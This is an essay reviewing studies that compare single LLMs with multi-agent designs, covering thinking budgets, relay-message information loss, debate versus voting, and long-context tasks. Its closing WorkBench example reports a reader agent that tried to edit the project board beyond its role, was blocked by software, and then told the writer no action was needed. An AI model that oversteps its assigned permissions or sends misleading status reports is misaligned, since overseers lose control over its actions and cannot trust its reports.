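The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over both datasets and four models (Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro).

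| Thinking tokens allowed | One model | Sequential | Parallel subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

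On average, the single model scored higher at every limit except 100 tokens, though three of the divided designs came within a point of it at 10,000. The limit was only a maximum, and those three designs used far more computation than the single model. On FRAMES, with 10,000 tokens allowed, Qwen3 used an average of 1,307 alone and 5,571 in an ensemble, and got 26.3% right both ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes did better in a divided design. With 500 tokens allowed on FRAMES, it got 60.0% right alone and 66.0% in both the sequential and debate designs.

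The exception at 100 tokens seems to come largely from how Gemini handles budgets. The two open models stayed within the limit, and with them the sequential design led the single model by only 2 points. The limit is only a guide for the Gemini models, and with them the lead was 13 points. On FRAMES, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported an average of 281 thinking tokens in the sequential design and 84 when working alone, with a limit of 100 in both cases.

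Gemini's token counts are also unreliable. With 10,000 tokens allowed on MuSiQue, the reported count for Gemini 2.5 Flash working alone was 1,687, but its displayed thoughts came to only about 359. Raising the limit above 1,000 hardly lengthened the displayed thoughts. A divided design calls the model several times and gets new thoughts each time, so it can do more visible reasoning under the same nominal budget. Tran and Kiela partly corrected for this by telling the single model to list ambiguities and compare interpretations before answering. With 100 tokens allowed on MuSiQue, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 26.3% to 35.2%, above all five divided designs.

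The single model and the sequential design failed on different questions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, only the single model was right on 124 of 1,175 MuSiQue questions, and only the sequential design was right on 72. The sequential design considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes led it to a right answer the single model never reached and sometimes to a wrong one. In 23 of its 124 losses, the right answer appeared in the workers' thoughts but not in the final answer. The same happened to the single model in 9 of its 72 losses.

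With Gemini 3 Pro Preview and no limit on thinking, the gap nearly vanished. The single model got 49.1% right and the sequential design 48.9%.

### Damaged reasoning

Tran and Kiela's proof assumes that a single model makes perfect use of its context, and they expected divided designs to catch up where it doesn't. They tested this by damaging Qwen3's reasoning on MuSiQue, with a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens:

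| Damage to the model's thinking | One model | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 22.9% |
| 30% of tokens replaced at random | 24.3% | 21.7% |
| 50% replaced | 23.1% | 22.3% |
| 70% replaced | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| 70% masked | 22.0% | 23.1% |
| 70% deleted | 22.9% | 21.5% |
| 30 irrelevant sentences added | 25.6% | 23.3% |

The sequential design won only when the software had masked or replaced most of the thinking. But the software damaged only the thinking, leaving the question and the workers' messages to one another intact. The experiment suggests that written notes protect a system against corrupted reasoning. It provides little evidence about long documents, because the prompts contained none.

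### What a relay message removes and what it loses

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, start with a system that divides a task among workers without losing any information. Any run by a single model can be cut into stretches, with one worker for each. The first worker gets the whole task, works until the first cut and passes on its complete context. The second continues exactly as the single model would have, and so on, so the last worker ends with the same context as the single model and gives the same answer. Dividing a task therefore needn't change the result if messages can be as long as necessary, and any difference comes from shortening them.

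Let M be one worker's full context and m the relay message it sends. Let X be the next worker's own instructions and Y the result that worker should produce. Yu and colleagues define

```
relay information loss  Δ  =  I(M; Y | X) − I(m; Y | X)
```

This is the information about the right result that the next worker loses by seeing only the message instead of the full context. By the data processing inequality, it can't be negative. If it is zero, the message is sufficient for that worker.

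To weigh this loss against the benefit of a shorter context, they give each message a cost:

```
cost of a message         =  I(M; m) − β · I(m; Y | X)
cost of the full context  =  H(M) − β · I(M; Y | X)
gain from shortening      =  H(M | m) − β · Δ
```

The third line is the second minus the first. H(M | m) is the amount of context the message removes, and the weight β represents the receiving model's capability. Shortening helps if the context removed exceeds β times the information lost. Yu and colleagues expect β to be higher for stronger models. These models can pick out what they need from a cluttered context, so they gain less from a short message and lose more when a fact is missing.

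Suppose a context contains 1,000 bits and a message keeps 200 of them, leaving out 5 bits that the next worker needs. The gain is 800 − 5β, which is positive if β is below 160. Yu and colleagues don't measure β for any model, so the formula can't predict which design will work better here. It also counts every removed bit as a benefit, even if it wouldn't have distracted the reader. The algebra is correct, but experiments are needed to find out whether shorter contexts make models more accurate.

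There is some evidence that agents can do better with fewer message links between them. *Cut the Crap* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) randomly removed 10 to 30% of the links between four GPT-3.5 agents, and accuracy rose by up to 2.83%.

### Gains for weak, medium and strong models

Yu and colleagues compared three systems with the same maximum number of steps. The first was a plain single model. The second was a single model that followed a planner's subtasks in order but kept everything in one context. The third, the divided system, gave each of those subtasks to a separate worker, which saw only its instructions and a relay message. They used a weak model (Qwen2.5-7B), a medium one (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (Qwen3.5-27B), though even the strong one is far from today's best.

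They used five tests:

- **ALFWorld** simulates household tasks in text. An explorer finds an object and reports its location, and an executor does the rest.
- **WideSearch** asks for a table of facts from the web. Three workers fill in separate parts and send each other nothing.
- **TravelPlanner** asks for an itinerary. One worker chooses transport and cities, and others choose rooms, restaurants and attractions. Some checks concern common sense, and others concern hard constraints such as the total budget.
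- **WebShop** simulates an online shop. A searcher summarises products for a second worker, which buys one.
- **WorkBench** simulates office software. A reader looks up information and a writer makes the changes.

Yu and colleagues judged from the structure of the tasks that short messages would be enough for ALFWorld, WideSearch and TravelPlanner's common-sense checks, but would lose needed facts in the other cases. The table gives the divided system's lead in percentage points for the weak, medium and strong models, in that order. The middle column lists the gains they report, and the last column is derived from their published scores.

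| Test | Lead over the same subtasks in one context | Lead over a plain single model |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | +19.4 / +15.7 / +2.3 | 0.0 / −1.5 / −6.0 |
| WideSearch | +7.9 / +6.3 / +2.8 | +11.4 / +14.1 / +2.6 |
| TravelPlanner, common sense | +1.1 / +18.3 / +2.8 | +1.1 / +10.0 / +4.4 |
| WebShop | +8.0 / +8.6 / −0.3 | +5.0 / −5.0 / +0.3 |
| WorkBench | −0.5 / −8.6 / −1.4 | −3.4 / −6.2 / −3.4 |
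| TravelPlanner, hard constraints | +1.7 / +16.1 / −23.3 | +1.7 / +11.6 / −17.7 |

The middle column mostly fits the theory. The divided system always leads where short messages should be sufficient. Its lead is smaller or negative for the strong model where short messages should lose information, especially on TravelPlanner's hard constraints.

However, the comparison depends heavily on the choice of baseline. The gains on ALFWorld come from runs with worked examples in the prompt, and in those runs the plain single-model system matched or beat the divided system with all three language models. Without examples, the divided system scored 54.5% against the plain system's 36.6% with the weak model, but 89.5% against 90.3% with the strong one.

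The planner's subtasks seem to have hurt the performance of the single model that followed them. In a separate test, giving the strong model the same subtasks in one context lowered its success on ALFWorld from 90.3% to 70.9%, and the other two models lost 6 to 7 points. Yu and colleagues conclude that the gains come from isolating the workers, not from the plan. But isolation may also be offsetting harm caused by the plan, in which case a developer would do better not to divide the task at all. The clearest advantage over a plain single model is on WideSearch, where the workers don't need information from one another.

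The WorkBench results fit the capability explanation less well. If missing facts hurt stronger models more, the strong model should have lost the most, but it lost 1.4 points while the medium model lost 8.6. The models also come from two developers and differ in many ways besides capability. Yu and colleagues assigned each test to a category by judgement and did not measure the relay information loss, so a poor fit could mean that the theory is wrong or that a test is in the wrong category.

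They tested the effect of lost information more directly by deleting facts from the messages and changing nothing else. On ALFWorld, removing the object's location and state from the explorer's report lowered success by 1.5 points for the weak and medium models and by 5.2 points for the strong one. On WebShop, cutting the report down to the product's name lowered the medium model's success from 30.3% to 22.5% and the strong model's from 45.0% to 44.0%.

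These changes are all in the predicted direction, but most are small. The 1.5-point fall on ALFWorld is only two tasks out of 134, even though the location was almost the only thing the explorer had to report. The executor could presumably still find the object by looking around the house, and workers that can go back to the source in this way depend less on the message they receive.

### Enough for the next worker, too little for the one after

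Relay information loss, as Yu and colleagues define it, concerns only the next worker. A message can be perfect by this measure and still cause a failure later. Suppose three workers calculate the notebook bill, and only the first can see the order form:

```
worker 1:  order form            →  discounted price, £324
worker 2:  £324, add 20% tax     →  price with tax, £388.80
worker 3:  £388.80, add delivery, divide by 8 classes  →  ?
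```

Worker 2 needs only the discounted price and the tax rate in its instructions, so the first message loses nothing that worker 2 could use. But worker 3 needs the £12 delivery charge from the order form. If worker 3 calculates with free delivery, it answers £48.60 instead of the correct £50.10. If it has only the information that delivery costs £0, £4, £8 or £12, with equal probability, it is missing 2 bits, which worker 2 can't supply because it never received the delivery charge.

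According to Yu and colleagues, a message that is sufficient for the next worker is sufficient for a later one only if the next worker's result captures everything the later one needs from the earlier context. The price with tax doesn't include the delivery charge, so the condition fails here. Worker 1 could add the charge to its message and worker 2 could copy it, but worker 1 would have to be told what worker 3 needs. Letting worker 3 read the order form would also work, but it would make worker 3's context longer.

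The same thing happened in TravelPlanner. A user asked for a three-day trip from Oakland to Tucson for at most $1,400. Software gave each worker the constraints for its own part, but not the total budget. With the strong model, the workers' choices added up to $1,599, while the single-context version, which was given the limit, stayed within it. With GPT-4o-mini, the single-context version left two nights' accommodation blank, while the divided system produced a valid plan even without giving workers the budget.

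The loss in this example was avoidable, since including "$1,400 in total" would have taken only a few tokens, though the workers would still have needed to agree on how much each could spend. The strong model's 23.3-point deficit on hard constraints therefore partly reflects what the researchers chose to leave out of the instructions, and a better planner might reduce it.

A fixed message format can also discard what a later worker would need to correct a mistake. In one WorkBench task, dated Thursday 30 November 2023, the user wanted a deadline of "next Friday", meaning 8 December. The strong model's reader entered 1 December in the date field. The format had no place for the user's own words, and the writer had been told to trust the message, so it used the wrong date. The same model got the date right when it did the task in a single context.

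### Coordination, extra samples or extra thinking

A system of several agents usually makes more model calls than a single model does, and the extra calls can help even if the agents never communicate. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) separates three uses of computation: sampling several independent answers and voting, extending one line of reasoning, and coordinating, where at least one call reads what another line of work has produced.

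He analyzed experiments by Choi and colleagues (2025) in which a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average. A debate between five agents reached 71.5%, and a vote among five independent answers reached 74.7%. The debate's 4.5-point gain therefore combines a 7.6-point gain from sampling with a 3.1-point loss from coordination.

Five answers cost less than a five-agent debate, because agents in a debate answer repeatedly and read one another's messages. With K agents and T rounds, the number of independent samples that would use the same number of tokens is

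```
k  =  K·T + (T − 1)·K·(K − 1)·r
```

where r is the share of a sample's tokens that the model writes, as opposed to reads. For five agents, three rounds and r = 0.2, k is 15 + 8 = 23. To show that coordination helps, an experimenter should compare this debate with a vote among at least 23 samples. To show that it doesn't help, a cheaper baseline is enough if it does as well or better.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this approach to 516 multi-agent configurations from nine studies, including Tran and Kiela's. The multi-agent system beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these it no longer led once the baseline could sample several answers. Multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average than baselines with several samples or a matched budget. This average doesn't represent the whole literature, because six of the nine studies are sceptical audits. Many of the systems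 are also debates with no planner.

*PACE* also classifies Tran and Kiela's sequential design as longer thinking, because every worker reads the question, the plan and all the earlier results. Excluding that design changes the single model's average result in their experiments from a 0.7-point lead to a 0.2-point deficit. Their results give less support to the idea that communication does harm than to the idea that the other four designs gain little for the extra resources they use.

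Agents that all see the same evidence can't add information by talking, although the extra computation may help them use the evidence they have. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore also tested agents with different evidence. Five copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had to choose among four candidates. All five saw four criteria that favoured a wrong candidate, but each saw only two of the six criteria that favoured the right one.

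| System | Right answers | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One model with all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |
| Debate, evidence split | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Debate with messages from other questions | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| Vote among 30 answers, evidence split | 1.0% | 23,002 |

Debate did much better than voting while using almost the same resources. But it did worse than guessing, which would be right 25% of the time, and worse than a debate with irrelevant messages. The agents rarely shared what only they knew, and all of them mentioned all their private criteria in only 6% of cases. The evidence was easy to use once it was in one context, so most of the loss came from dividing it among the agents. These results come from one small model, and a planner that asked each worker to list its criteria might have avoided much of the problem.

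### Tasks too long for one context

The case for dividing the work is strongest when a single model would need a very long context. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) compares the risks of the two approaches. A single model becomes more likely to make a mistake at each step as its context grows. Workers in a series each start with a fresh context, but something may go wrong at each handover.

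Their running example is a model that checks a ledger, where each transaction adds 400 tokens to its context. The chance of a mistake starts at about 1% per transaction and rises to 5% by the 22nd and 19% by the 100th. The table uses these figures to calculate the chance of finishing without a mistake if each worker handles five transactions. The 2% chance of a failed handover also comes from this example, and the 18% is an invented alternative.

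| Transactions | One model | Workers, 2% handover failures | Workers, 18% handover failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 85% | 71% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% | 41% |
| 50 | 6% | 41% | 8% |
| 100 | below 0.1% | 16% | 0.5% |

With good handovers, the workers are already slightly ahead at 10 transactions. With poor handovers, they are well behind at 20 and overtake the single model only on longer tasks, where both designs usually fail. The workers would never catch up if the chance of a mistake didn't rise with the length of the context, which is the case Tran and Kiela's proof describes.

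Anchan and Sen also tested the idea on a real ledger task with gpt-oss-20b. They separately measured the effect of context length and the loss from a handover, then used both to predict that five-step workers would start to win at about 10 transactions. The workers won at 20, 50 and 100, with success rates within 9 percentage points of the predictions. This is a better test than fitting a theory to results afterwards, but it covers one task and one model, and none of the ledgers was short enough for the single model to be expected to win.

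Research on long documents has found similar results. In *PARSER* (2026), a lead agent sends questions to small models that each read one piece of a document. Accuracy fell noticeably when the small models had to read whole documents, especially long ones. According to *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026), what matters is the longest context any one call has to process, not the total across all calls.

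A developer can shorten contexts without using a second model. In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025), one model opens a branch for a subtask, then replaces the branch's history with a short message to itself when the subtask is done. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes a model that can't see a whole document, so it reads the document in pieces or starts fresh copies of itself to handle parts. Both methods can lose details in the messages, so they have the same trade-off as a planner with workers.

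### Parallel searches and separate tools

Searches that don't depend on one another are also easy to divide, as WideSearch showed. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) cites the best-known result, Anthropic's report that a planner with subagents scored 90.2% higher than a single Claude Opus 4 agent on an internal research test. The planner and its subagents used about 15 times as many tokens, and Tran and Kiela note that Anthropic attributed much of the advantage of such systems to extra computation. A user who wants a wide search done quickly may still prefer the planner, since one model would have to do the searches in turn.

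The planner also has to pass on the right results. In *OrchBench*, Ren, He and colleagues (2026) had models write plans for workflows of up to 1,000 subtasks and simulated the outcomes. They found that preserving important information between agents mattered more than adding agents, and that the benefit of working in parallel shrank as coordination failures accumulated. Their simulator halves the quality of any result that the plan forgets to pass on, so part of this finding follows from that rule. The simulated scores correlated at 0.82 with the quality of real runs by six models, but leaving out one model lowered the correlation to 0.42.

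A third possible reason to divide the work is that a worker with separate tools, such as code execution or search over a private database, can add information the planner lacked. But a single model with the same tools could obtain the same information. Anchan and Sen cite an experiment by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which a division of labour designed by experts raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5 on a long-context task. *PACE* lists this result as a case in which the two systems had different tools, so the score increase can't show how much dividing the work helped.

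Dividing the work is easier to justify when one model can't have all the tools. For example, a developer may want the model that reads untrusted web pages to have no access to email. *PACE* lists parallel tools and isolated code execution as plausible cases for division, but its audit didn't test them. Restricting tools can also cause failures. In the WorkBench task with the "next Friday" deadline, GPT-4o-mini's reader worked out the right date and tried to add the new item to the project board itself. Software blocked the attempt because only the writer could make changes. The reader then sent the writer a message that no action was needed, and the writer did nothing.
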